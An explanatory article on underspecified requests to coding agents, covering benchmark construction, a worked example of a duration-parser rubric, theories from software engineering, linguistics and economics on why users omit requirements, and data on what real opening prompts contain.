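# Underspecified user requests to coding agents

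## What it means for a coding request to be underspecified

A coding agent is a language model that carries out requests in a software project by reading and editing files and running commands. A developer writes in ordinary English that a page crashes, or that a command should accept a new kind of input, and the agent searches the code, changes it, runs the project's tests and reports what it did. People rarely put everything they want into the first message. After seeing the agent's work, they add a condition, correct a misreading or withdraw a requirement.

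The model gets its tools from a program around it called the harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on tasks with missing information, distinguishes the model, which interprets the available information and proposes actions, from the harness, which assembles what the model sees and manages the loop in which it uses tools. A session is one recorded conversation between a user and a coding agent, including the agent's actions. It is made up of turns, each consisting of one user message and everything the agent does before the next one, which may be a single reply or an hour of editing. The first user message is the opening prompt, and a later message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the agent's last work is pushback.

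Most published scores for coding agents come from single-turn benchmarks, which give the agent the whole task in one message and grade only the final code. The best-known family of these benchmarks goes back to SWE-bench. To build a task of this type for *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) search a project's history for two consecutive commits (saved states of the code) that together capture the resolution of an issue, meaning a bug report or a feature request. The agent starts from the older commit. Changes to test files between the two commits form the test patch, and all other changes form the gold patch, the solution that the project's own developers wrote. The tests become hidden tests, automatic checks that the agent never sees and that decide whether its code counts as correct. Some fail on the old code and must pass afterwards ("fail-to-pass"), while others already passed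 and must keep passing ("pass-to-pass"). Engineers pack the project and its dependencies into a container so that every agent works in the same environment, and they discard tasks whose tests give different results from run to run. The agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks for which its final code passes the tests.

People who build benchmarks that grade code by running tests have to treat underspecification as a defect, because an agent that gets only the raw issue text might write sensible code and still fail. Deng and colleagues found commit messages "unstructured, incomplete, or entirely missing", and note that real issues are usually settled through long exchanges among users, contributors and maintainers. Their human annotators therefore rewrite each issue, add a list of requirements based on the tests, and supply the name of any function the tests call by name. Deng and colleagues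 concede that real tasks can be underspecified and call the version without the added requirements "potentially interesting", but their published scores come from the version that includes them.

### Requirements and gaps

A requirement is one condition that the finished software must meet for the user to accept it. A request is underspecified when several materially different programs would satisfy it and the user would accept only some of them. Differences in the names of internal variables are not material, so they don't make a request underspecified. Differences in behavior don't make it underspecified either if the user would accept any of the resulting programs. For example, a user who answers "your call" when asked about a behavior has no requirement on that point for the agent to discover.

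A machine can partly check whether two programs differ materially. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which clarifying questions (questions an agent asks the user in order to learn a requirement) are worth asking. For each candidate question, a model writes two plausible answers, A and B, and then writes three programs assuming each answer. All six programs run on the same set of at least seven inputs. For each answer, an output counts as stable when at least two of the three programs agree on it. If the stable outputs for A and B differ on even one input, the question concerns a real difference in behaviour. Finding no difference proves little, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, because the chosen inputs may miss one on which the programs differ. The check also covers only the first half of the definition, since it can show that the programs differ but not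 whether the user cares about the difference.

Ambiguity is narrower than underspecification. An ambiguous request contains a phrase with several readings, such as "sort by date" in a project whose records have both a creation date and a modification date. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from missing information partly by what is visible in the request. The text of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings, whereas a request that withholds information doesn't show that anything is missing. Huang and colleagues built pairs of requests that show the difference. One original task asked for a precise line count of a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary", and the version with missing information names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

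Usage varies, and Huang and colleagues call both kinds "task underspecification". Under the definition above, an ambiguous phrase can make a request underspecified, though the ambiguity is harmless if the records turn out to have only one date. An agent may also miss a visible ambiguity. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from benchmark tasks, found that replacing details with vague terms such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions. It suggests that deleting the detail outright may make the gap easier to notice.

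A request's length is a poor guide to whether it is underspecified. "Find me all users" is four words long and may be complete. "This crashes on empty input—fix it", an example from *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), leaves open whether the program should return an empty result, show an error or fall back on a default. Long requests can leave out the same kind of detail. The real opening prompts that Kim and colleagues studied averaged about 1,400 characters, but most contained little beyond a statement of the problem.

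Removing a detail from a request can change the goal instead of leaving the request underspecified. Pu and colleagues give the example of dropping the age limit from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, which leaves a different but complete request that an agent fulfils correctly by returning everybody. To catch such cases, they look for shortened requests on which every run fails the original check but all runs end in the same state. A language model then judges whether that state fulfils the shortened request. Goals also change over time in real sessions. Someone may ask for all users on Monday and only the young ones on Tuesday because the marketing campaign has changed. Monday's request was complete, but in a transcript this person may look exactly like someone who wanted the age limit from the start and forgot to type it.

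### Who can fill a gap

Many gaps never need to reach the user, because the repository (the project's files and their history) already contains the answer in its existing code, its documentation or its tests. Pu and colleagues decide which gaps these are by experiment. They remove a piece of information from a complete task and run agents on the result several times. If the agents succeed and always end in the same state, the gap is benign. If some runs succeed and the end states vary, it is divergent, and if no run succeeds, it is outcome-critical. Before the runs, a model ranks each piece of information by

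priority = criticality × (1 − guessability),

with both quantities scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A detail that would sink the task and that nobody could guess gets a 1, and an equally vital detail that the agent could easily work out gets a 0.

This method produced 233 variants of 13 office tasks set in a simulated software company. Agents always failed on 146 variants, had mixed results on 54 and reliably recovered the missing information on 15; the other 18 turned out to be new tasks. These proportions are weak evidence about everyday requests, because the method tends to select details that matter and are hard to guess. The labels also depend on which agents were tested, since a stronger model may infer details that a weaker one misses.

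Only the user can fill the remaining gaps, which can be unsaid or unformed requirements. An unsaid requirement is one the user already has but has not stated, such as a company ban on a certain library that the user knows about but forgets to mention. An unformed requirement is one the user comes to have only after seeing a result or being asked, as when a user sees the finished page and realizes that the totals belong at the top.

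Unsaid and unformed requirements are hard to tell apart from outside, because both show up as a late message. For example, *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the user in a benchmark. Its prompt instructs the model to behave like a developer who looks at the code and only then realises that some things are wrong, as a person with unformed requirements would. But the same prompt contains the full list of requirements from the beginning, so all of them are unsaid in the sense used here, and the model only imitates forming them.

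### A worked example: the duration parser

Raghavendra and colleagues also print part of a scoring rubric for a function in qutebrowser, a web browser controlled from the keyboard. The function converts times written as text into milliseconds for the `:later` command, which runs another command after a delay. In January 2021 the browser's main developer, Florian Bruhin, announced that `:later` now accepted times such as `5m` or `1h5m2s`, where it had previously accepted only milliseconds (Bruhin (2021), in *qutebrowser v2.0.0 released (with better adblocker)!*). The rubric has 14 items with weights that add up to 100, and the seven printed items account for 57.

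Suppose a developer had typed only "Make :later accept durations like 5m or 1h5m2s" to an agent. The table compares that request with the seven requirements. The last column is a judgement about this hypothetical developer, and readers could dispute several entries.

| Requirement | Check | Weight | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up minutes and seconds | "1m1s" gives 61000 | 7 | Inferable |
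| Add up hours, minutes and seconds | "1h1m1s" gives 3661000 | 12 | Inferable |
| Put `parse_duration` in the project's `utils.py` | One string in, one integer out | 6 | File inferable, name unsaid |
| Read a bare whole number as seconds | "60" gives 60000 | 8 | Unsaid |
| Accept units in any order | "1s1h" equals "1h1s" | 9 | Possibly unformed |
| Reject negative values | "-1" and "-1s" give -1 | 8 | Rejection inferable, the value -1 unsaid |
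| Reject fractions | "60.4s" gives -1 | 7 | Possibly unformed |

The bare number is the most instructive row because following the repository leads to the wrong answer. In Bruhin's 2018 source code, `later` takes an integer called `ms`, the number of milliseconds to wait. A careful agent that read this file would have good reason to leave "60" at 60 milliseconds, so that people's existing shortcuts kept working. Otherwise, a shortcut that reloaded a page after 500 milliseconds would wait eight minutes and twenty seconds. Seconds also have a precedent, since *Delaying*, the manual page for the Unix command `sleep`, defines a number without a unit as seconds. But qutebrowser's current manual, *Commands*, gives the argument as hours, minutes and seconds "or a number for milliseconds", and the rubric marks that reading as wrong. A maintainer could easily have had no view on the matter until an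 old shortcut misfired, in which case this requirement also belongs among the unformed ones.

The old code is more helpful for negative values. It rejects them with the message "I can't run something in the past!", so an agent can infer that a negative delay is an error, but not that the new function should signal the error by returning -1. A user might not notice whether the function returns -1, because the old check could still catch that value and show the same message. A hidden test that calls the function directly does distinguish the two designs, so the -1 may be a requirement of the test rather than the user.

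Hardly anyone who asks for a function that parses "5m" has already decided how it should handle "1s1h" or "60.4s", and programmers who do decide can reasonably disagree. For example, a published Rust library that happens to share the function's name, *parse_duration*, accepts units in any order, as the rubric requires, but it also accepts decimals and negative numbers, and computes "1 day -1 hour" as 23 hours.

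Two programs are reasonable here. Program A keeps the old meaning of a bare number, requires hours, minutes and seconds in that order, allows decimals, and raises an error on anything else. Program B follows the rubric.

| Input | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| "5m" | 300000 | 300000 |
| "1h5m2s" | 3902000 | 3902000 |
| "60" | 60 | 60000 |
| "1s1h" | error | 3601000 |
| "-1" | error | -1 |
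| "60.4s" | 60400 | -1 |

Both programs do what the one-line request asks and give the same output on its two examples. But Program A would lose 32 of the rubric's 100 points on the last four rows, and it would fail the whole task under hidden tests that checked the same values.

### Guessing, asking and showing a draft

An agent that receives the one-line request has to guess, ask or show a draft, and which of these is sensible depends partly on the kind of gap. Guessing is right for "1m1s". It is risky for "60", and Fang and colleagues point out that a silent wrong guess does more harm as later work builds on it. An agent can reduce the risk by stating its assumption, but first it has to notice that it is making one. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research questions rather than write code, the most common response to an underspecified query was to answer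 with no sign of having recognised the gap. Asking suits a requirement that the developer has left unsaid, since they can answer at once. But Pu and colleagues note that asking interrupts the user, holds up the work and, when an agent does it too much, reduces the user's trust. If the agent asks about "1s1h" before any code exists, the developer may not have an answer.

When users haven't yet formed their requirements, it is often better to give them a plan, draft, code change or running version to inspect before the work is finished. A short list of sample inputs and outputs would let the developer see that 60 has become a whole minute. But a draft comes too late when the missing information concerns what the agent may do while working. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the agent must set the permissions on a directory, and it breaks a rule if it opens a forbidden credential file along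 the way, even if the final permissions are correct. A draft also helps only with the behavior the user checks. A developer who approves the change after seeing `5m` work could have either program.

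## Theories of why people leave requirements out

Programmers complained about incomplete requirements from clients decades before coding agents existed, and most explanations for the omissions come from that period or from research on language, contracts and choice. All but one assume a human listener. The explanations differ on whether the user has the requirement in mind at the start. If the user hasn't formed it yet, even a carefully written opening prompt won't include it; otherwise the user could have typed it, and a theory has to explain why they didn't. Developers' own accounts can't settle the question, because someone who dislikes a result may sincerely believe that they wanted something else all along.

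### Requirements that form late

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) makes the best-known argument that clients can't state their requirements in advance. It separates the accidental difficulty of expressing a program as code from the essential difficulty of working out what the program should be. Better languages and faster machines had already reduced the accidental difficulty. The remaining difficulty was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

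Deciding what a program should do is hard because it can be in so many states that nobody thinks through them all. It is also hard to picture how a program will behave, because software has no equivalent of a floor plan, on which an architect's client might notice a missing door. Brooks concluded that "the client does not know what he wants", and that even with an engineer's help no client can specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. Asking for software that works like the old paper system doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody wants exactly that.

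A coding agent writes much of the code but, on this account, leaves most of the decisions about what to build to the user. Opening prompts should therefore stay incomplete however good agents become, and users should add requirements soon after they first run something. They should also leave out more when asking for an interactive page than for a function that computes a known formula. Brooks recommended rapid prototyping, and since an agent can often produce a prototype in minutes, a user who takes that advice will send a short prompt and see what comes back. But *No Silver Bullet* describes a typical prototype as one that performs the main tasks and makes no attempt to handle invalid input, so it wouldn't help the developer in the duration example decide how to handle "60.4s".

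*On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) describes two ways in which building software changes what people ask for. First, the implementation may impose a limit. If a programmer stores a stack (a list that returns its newest item first) in a fixed-size array, the stack's depth may be limited, and the specification then has to change to allow for that. Second, the implementation may add a feature. If the programmer builds an editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine, the command will also accept wildcards, and the client may decide to keep them. So two users who send the same prompt and receive different code should end up with different requirements, and their later messages should mention things the code introduced.

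In the stack example, though, a client who objects to the limit may have wanted a program that doesn't fail on large inputs all along, and the array only exposed that unstated requirement. The wildcards are a better example, because people may not have wanted them until they became available.

Parnas and Clements write in *A Rational Design Process* that most people who commission software don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the programmers everything they do know. Even with complete requirements, programmers would discover many relevant facts only while building, and some of those facts would force them to undo earlier decisions. The paper still advises teams to write down the requirements as far as they can before coding, arguing that looking for the facts first leads to better designs and less backtracking. It says users are rarely equipped to write such a document, so developers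 should draft it, mark what is still unknown and ask the users to review it. If that advice works, developers could find many of the requirements that seem to form late by looking for them at the start.

In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, Parnas and Clements recommend that when a change invalidates the design documents, the team rewrite them as if the change had been part of the original design. This helps the next maintainer, but the documents no longer show which requirements came late. Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family have a similar problem, since some of their requirements may have arisen during the work that an agent now has to repeat.

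Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, describes users who can't tell you what they want, "but I'll know it when I see it". A 2007 volume from the National Academies Press agrees about user interfaces, saying that the right requirements emerge as people build prototypes and use them. Users who don't know what they want can also give a wrong answer instead of leaving the requirement out, as happened in a project described in Boehm's *Spiral Development* (2000).

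In the early 1980s a large government organization hired the engineering company TRW to build an information system for more than a thousand users. Relying largely on surveys of those users, they wrote a contract requiring the system to respond in less than one second. After 2,000 pages of requirements, the architects found that only a highly customized design with more than 25 minicomputers could respond that fast, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built a prototype and found that users would be satisfied 90 percent of the time with a four-second response, which a $30 million design could deliver.

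Pressing people for a complete specification can lead them to fill gaps with requirements they don't really have. Boehm mentions an editor whose specification required a button on the window for every operation, which left too little room to edit anything. If people leave out many requirements because they haven't worked out what they want, those who write longer opening prompts should withdraw more requirements later. If they mostly know what they want but don't say it, longer prompts should only lead to fewer corrections.

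Boehm set out several limits to this argument. Fully elaborated specifications work best for compilers and secure operating systems. Letting a product evolve from early versions works badly when several programs developed separately must later work together, when temporary workarounds become permanent constraints, or when new software replaces a large, tangled system piece by piece. An agent working in an old codebase may face all of these conditions, and the user will then learn less from a quick draft, which will also be harder to undo.

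Most of this evidence is professional experience, and Berry and Wing (1984) interpret some of the same experience differently. They observe that teams have produced good software both by first writing a specification and by first building a prototype. With either method, the team was thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when it wrote the final program, and Berry and Wing propose that this may matter more than anything else about the two methods. If they are right, a user who spent ten minutes listing what could go wrong might find much of what a running draft would have shown, without needing to see one.

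### Preferences that people construct while choosing

Psychologists have argued that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the experiments behind this view. In one, participants at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The riskier bet offered two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten chances of losing five. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

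The explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough downward, while people choosing focus more on the odds. The gap was even wider in a problem about road safety. When people chose directly between two programs, 67 percent took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and only 4 percent of their answers implied the same choice.

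Coding agents ask users for numbers, such as the longest acceptable loading time, and for choices, such as which of two working versions of a page they prefer. The same developer may give conflicting answers to the two kinds of question. The one-second response time seems to be an example, since it came from surveys and did not hold up in a trial. A clarifying question might therefore create the requirement it was meant to collect. Slovic quotes a recommendation that survey designers see themselves as architects who help build a value, not archaeologists who uncover one. The same advice applies to anyone who writes an agent's questions.

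How far this applies to software is uncertain. Economists tried for years to eliminate the reversals, and according to Slovic they finally succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experienced developers may have fairly stable preferences on questions such as how to report an error, because they get plenty of repetition and feedback on them. They get much less on the layout of a page they will build once.

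There is also evidence that the preferences people construct while making a decision don't last. In two experiments by Simon et al. (2008), people's preferences changed during the decision, but the changes had disappeared a week later in one and within 15 minutes in the other. A requirement a user forms while comparing two drafts may be equally short-lived. Asking again a week later would be an easy check, though a user who has to maintain the result may have grown attached to it by then.

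Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, objects that researchers drew sweeping conclusions from rather unusual tasks. People find it hard to judge a figure on its own and fall back on any available comparison, which makes their preferences look less settled than they are. Simonson thinks people also have stable preferences, sometimes for things that don't exist yet, and that these influence them most when they experience the thing itself. *The Synthesis of Preference* agrees that the view of preferences as constructed may have gone too far. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, counters that preferences can be both stable and constructed, and that context can shape how people experience a thing as well as how they expect to experience it.

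This dispute points to requirements that fall between unsaid and unformed. For example, a developer may have a lasting dislike of crowded pages but no idea how many items make a page crowded, and may form the requirement "at most ten rows" only after seeing twelve. If Simonson is right, users' reactions to a running version should be more consistent than their answers to abstract questions, and an agent would learn more from showing the page than from asking about it.

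### Leaving out what the listener can supply

When users do know what they want, they may leave requirements out because the norms of conversation discourage saying more than necessary. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people expect each other to contribute whatever the purpose of a conversation requires at that stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that his maxim of quantity is to say as much as the purpose requires and no more. The listener infers the rest. For example, a driver who mentions being low on gas and is told there is a station around the corner will assume that it is open. The newer edition of the entry adds that people make such inferences all the time and are mostly unaware of it, which may be why users don't notice how much their prompts leave to the agent.

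A developer who asks for a browser's `:later` command to accept "5m" doesn't add that the browser should still start afterwards. If they did, a human colleague would wonder what they were worried about. The second half of Grice's maxim of quantity is to say no more than is needed. If users follow it, they will leave out whatever a competent colleague would take for granted and mention departures from normal practice. They will also write more for an agent that they believe has never seen the project.

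Another of Grice's maxims is that speakers should not go beyond their evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can conflict with the maxim of quantity. A user who sees a page crash but hasn't found the cause may reasonably report only the crash, because a wrong diagnosis could send the agent to the wrong file.

However, the maxim is hard to test as an explanation of real prompts. It doesn't say how much information a purpose requires, so almost any prompt can be justified afterwards. It also covers only the gaps that a listener could fill. Under the maxim, a developer who knew the old code and wanted `:later` to read a bare "60" as seconds should have said so. Grice's theory explains the omission only if the developer misjudged what the agent would assume.

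Psychologists who study conversation treat such misjudgments as normal and ask how people repair them. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied pairs of people in a communication task. In their model, the speaker offers a phrase for an object, and the partners repair, expand or replace it until both accept the result. They try to minimize their joint effort, a principle called least collaborative effort. The speaker therefore prefers to start with a simple phrase, since a perfect description would often take longer than a rough one and a correction. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) add that the partners only need to understand each other well enough for their current purposes. For example, a listener might confirm which object the speaker means by asking whether it is the small metal thing shaped like an L.

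In one theory, a short opening prompt is the first half of an exchange that the user expects to continue. If so, users would write less when the agent replies within seconds and more when it will work for an hour without them, because they would then correct any misunderstanding later and with more work. Someone who reads only the opening prompt would find the request less complete than the user intended.

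In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's model, a listener usually accepts a phrase by letting the conversation continue. An agent that starts editing immediately therefore appears to accept the request, whether or not it has understood it. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how partners keep checking what they both know. For example, a man who calls his feet "my dogs" has to make sure the other person realizes what he means. A user who watches files change on a screen gets little evidence that the agent has understood, and may take its silence for agreement until the work is finished.

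Davies (2006) tested whether speakers minimize joint effort. Davies turned several principles of conversation into hypotheses about behavior, coded dialogues for how much effort each participant put into their utterances, and compared the predictions statistically. The results suggest that people mostly save their own effort, since that principle predicted behavior better than the principle of least collaborative effort.

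The two principles are hard to tell apart with a coding agent because the user's own effort is most of the joint effort. The user has to write, wait and check, but need not care whether the agent finds the work tiresome. The principles lead to different behavior when an omission makes work for someone else. If a colleague would have to correct the code in review, a user who minimizes joint effort will write the extra sentence, while a user who saves only their own effort will skip it.

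### Knowledge that users can't easily put into words

People leave some requirements out because they can't readily state them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, called such knowledge tacit and said that we can know more than we can tell. Programmers who have worked on a project for years know which modules are fragile and what a normal function looks like there, and they use this knowledge without stating it. Brooks saw the same difficulty in expert systems, programs of the 1980s that applied rules gathered from specialists. Their builders needed experts who were articulate and self-analytical enough to know why they did things, and then needed a way to extract their knowledge.

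If developers leave requirements out because their knowledge of the project is tacit, asking them "Is there anything else I should know?" will bring out very little, but they will reject a change that breaks a convention within seconds of seeing it. An agent may also learn some of these conventions by studying earlier changes to the code. Newcomers to a project should leave out less of this knowledge because they have less of it.

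The tacit knowledge explanation is too easy to apply afterwards, because any late objection can pass for tacit knowledge, even one the developer invented on the spot. One way to check is to show the same change separately to several people on the team. If they all reject it for the same reason, and none had mentioned that reason beforehand, the convention probably already existed. If each objects to something different, unformed requirements or personal taste are more likely explanations.

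Hariharan Subramonyam and colleagues developed the only theory here that began with language models. Their "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a person's goal and a prompt that would achieve it. Users may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model to do it, or what output to expect. Not knowing what the task should be belongs with the unformed requirements. The other two can lead users to omit a requirement they would gladly have typed, because they can't tell what the model needs to be told. For example, a developer who has seen an agent find the right test file unprompted may assume it will also find the deployment rules, even though they are in a document the agent can't open.

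If the gulf of envisioning is the cause, practice with a particular agent should improve people's prompts without necessarily making them longer, since users would learn which details to add and which to drop. Switching to another agent should make their prompts worse for a while. Showing users the agent's assumptions before it starts should help immediately, because they could see what it had missed. But the theory may describe a temporary difficulty. Users have less to learn about phrasing instructions when an agent reads the project and interprets plain English well. Predicting what the agent will produce is a more persistent problem, and this part of the theory resembles Brooks's point that people can't easily imagine a program in action.

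### When a requirement is worth writing down

The economic theory of incomplete contracts explains why people might leave terms out even when they haven't forgotten them or failed to imagine them. A contract that covered every contingency would cost too much to write, so sensible parties leave gaps and agree, explicitly or not, on who decides when a gap matters. Some gaps also remain because the parties can't foresee an event, or because no court could verify whether it had happened. As in least collaborative effort, people postpone details that may never matter.

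Boehm advises specifying a software feature precisely when leaving it vague is risky, and leaving it open when specifying it is risky. A mismatch between a main contractor's software and a subcontractor's can be disastrous, so the interface between them should be specified exactly. The layout of a screen can be left open, because programmers can change it easily and an early decision may lock in an awkward design. Users who follow this logic will describe actions they can't undo precisely, such as deleting customer records, and say little about the color of a button.

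The comparison with contracts is imperfect. Contract theory is largely about parties with conflicting interests, one of whom may demand more money once the other depends on them. A coding agent doesn't ask for more money when the user changes their mind, so users can tolerate larger gaps in their requests than firms can in their contracts. The theory also assumes that people leave things out on purpose, but someone who forgets to mention a banned library didn't choose to omit it and saves little or no time by doing so.

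A small model shows what deliberate omission would look like. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a user already has a requirement and could state it at a cost of *w* minutes. With probability *p* the agent would supply it unasked. If the agent doesn't, the user notices with probability *q* and spends *r* minutes on a correction. An error that the user fails to notice eventually costs *u* minutes. The user should state the requirement at once if

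w < (1 − p)[q r + (1 − q) u].

The right-hand side is the expected loss from leaving the requirement out. Boehm similarly multiplied the probability of a loss by its size to decide how long to test a product before shipping it.

Suppose *w* is 2 minutes, *q* is 0.9, *r* is 3 minutes and *u* is 60 minutes. Each time the agent fails to supply the requirement, the user loses an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.7 minutes. If *p* is 0.8, the average loss from leaving the requirement out is 0.2 × 8.7 = 1.74 minutes. This is less than the 2 minutes it takes to write the requirement, so the user should leave it out. If *p* is 0.7, the average loss is 2.61 minutes, so the user should write it down. The two options take the same time on average when *p* is about 0.77.

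Better agents should therefore get shorter prompts, because each improvement in *p* pushes more requirements over the line. An analyst who saw only the prompts might think that users were getting lazier. But the 8.7 minutes consist mostly of errors that the user doesn't notice. Those make up a tenth of the agent's misses and more than two thirds of the cost, so the answer depends heavily on how well the user reviews the work:

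| Share of misses the user notices (*q*) | Expected cost of a miss, in minutes | Leave the requirement out if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 20.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 31.5 | 0.94 |

A user who notices every unstated requirement the agent misses can write very short prompts even for a mediocre agent, but a user who notices only half of them should spell out the requirements even for a very good agent.

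With the weaker agent, at *p* = 0.7, the user writes down all 100 such requirements, which takes 200 minutes and leaves no errors if the agent follows written instructions. With the better agent, at *p* = 0.8, the user leaves them all out. The agent misses 20, of which the user corrects 18 in 54 minutes. The other two eventually take another 120 minutes, for a total of 174. Leaving the requirements out is therefore the right choice for the user because it saves 26 minutes, even though the software is worse, with two hidden errors instead of none.

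Now suppose the user believes *q* is 0.9 when it is 0.5. The user writes the same prompts but misses ten errors, and the total comes to 630 minutes, more than three times as long as writing everything down would take. People can easily make this mistake because they remember the errors they caught and have no record of the ones they missed. The mistake gets worse if they check less carefully as the agent becomes more reliable, since *q* then falls while *p* rises.

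The model simplifies by treating the effort of a correction as fixed, although a correction takes more effort once later work depends on the mistake. It also assumes that the user already has the requirement in mind and only has to decide whether to type it. The model can represent an unformed requirement by giving it a very high *w* before the first draft, because the user would need a long time to think of it, and a low *w* afterwards. Waiting for the draft then takes less effort, provided that the draft reveals the problem.

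### Predictions that would tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can apply in a single session, and a record of late corrections can't by itself show how much each one contributes. A researcher could ask users, before the agent starts, to list every condition that would make them reject the result, and then keep the list from the agent. A requirement that comes up late was unsaid if it is on the list, and unformed, tacit or forgotten if it isn't. Making the list could itself lead people to form requirements, so the study would also need a comparison group that doesn't make one. The table adds further tests to this design.

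| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users learn what they want by seeing results | Users who see a draft discover more new requirements than users who get the same time to think | Thinking time alone works as well |
| The code suggests new requirements | Users with the same request but different drafts end up wanting different things | Their final requirements agree |
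| Users construct preferences when asked | A different form of question changes the answer, and many answers don't last a week | Answers agree across questions and weeks |
| Users omit what a competent listener would supply | Users add project conventions when told that the agent is new to the project | The same conventions stay missing |
| Users save only their own effort | Prompts stay short even when a colleague must fix the resulting errors | Users write more to spare the colleague |
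| Project knowledge is tacit | Teammates separately reject the same violation, though none of them had listed the rule | Each teammate objects to something different |
| Users can't tell what the agent needs to hear | Seeing the agent's assumptions before work starts leads users to add requirements from their lists | Users approve the assumptions and correct them later |
| Users weigh the cost of writing against the risk | Users state the requirements whose absence would be costly or hard to notice, and drop others as agents improve | Omissions are unrelated to cost or to the agent's ability |

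## What opening prompts leave out and what the omissions cost

Most people start a session with a coding agent by describing a problem and adding very little else. Kim and colleagues sorted the contents of 718 real opening prompts and 1,229 benchmark tasks into the same categories to see what such prompts lack. They then removed categories step by step from benchmark tasks that contained all of them, to find out which omissions make agents fail.

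### What 718 opening prompts contain

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) published sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log. From an early snapshot of 5,851 sessions, Kim and colleagues kept the first user message of each session if it asked for new code or for debugging, which left 1,589 messages. Users had written fewer than half of these, because a language model had written 542 and other tools had inserted or wrapped the text of another 273. Kim and colleagues dropped those and 56 others, such as messages that gave only a link to an issue, which left 718 prompts.

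Nearly all of the machine-written messages were plans from Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent proposes its work before it edits anything. These 523 plans opened about a third of the 1,589 sessions. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of what people type, but it means the 718 prompts don't represent users who settle the details with an agent first and then open a new session with the result.

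GPT-5.4 assigned each piece of a prompt to a category. For a bug, the categories are the problem statement (the failure the user observed), the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce the bug, the environment (such as the operating system and package versions) and additional information such as links and dates. For a feature request, they are the problem statement (the feature itself), the motivation and additional information. The benchmark tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro and from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that professional developers had checked.

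| Task type | Kind of information | Real prompts that include it | Benchmark tasks that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Problem statement | 99.8% | 100% |
| Bug fix | Desired behavior | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix | Reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix | Environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fix | Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature request | Problem statement | 99.7% | 100% |
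| Feature request | Motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature request | Additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real prompts, 64.2 percent contained only a problem statement, compared with 2.5 percent of the benchmark tasks. Including prompts that add only links, dates and similar extras raises the shares to 88 percent and 7 percent.

The 88 percent is not the share of requests that are underspecified. One of the tasks that Kim and colleagues reduced to a bare problem statement asks for a `skip-checks` option on a command in the web framework Django, and a competent programmer needs little more than that. Another asks the agent to fix the documentation tool Sphinx, which wrongly reports a duplicate glossary term when two terms differ only in capitalization. The agent could treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms, or as one term and drop the warning. Both requests fall into the same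 category, but only the Sphinx request leaves a material choice open.

Part of the gap also comes from the benchmark. For SWE-Bench Pro, Kim and colleagues merged each issue with a list of requirements that the benchmark's annotators had written with access to the tests. Users have no such list when they write an opening prompt, and its inclusion probably accounts for some of the 73.5 percent of bug reports that state the desired behavior.

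Mistakes by the language model can't explain a difference of this size. People who checked its work on the SWE-chat prompts found 93.2 percent of the assignments fully appropriate. The choice of users is a bigger concern. Baumann and colleagues warn that developers who opt into public logging are early adopters working on public code, and that their sessions may not resemble those in company codebases. About 16 percent of the sessions in the September 2026 release come from the repository of Entire, which makes the logging tool. That release is three times as large as the first and draws on 707 repositories instead of 205, so someone could now repeat the count on a broader sample.

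*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant inside a company. In 53 percent of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, the user opened with a clear symptom and no view about its cause. The paper's categories differ from those behind the 88 percent figure, so it doesn't confirm that figure, but it does suggest that the habit of reporting a symptom and leaving the rest to the agent isn't limited to open-source developers.

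### Few kinds of information can still mean many words

The real prompts averaged 1,427 characters, and the averages for four conventional benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776. Descriptions in the benchmark with the lowest average were only 17 percent longer than the real prompts on average, but they came with far more kinds of information.

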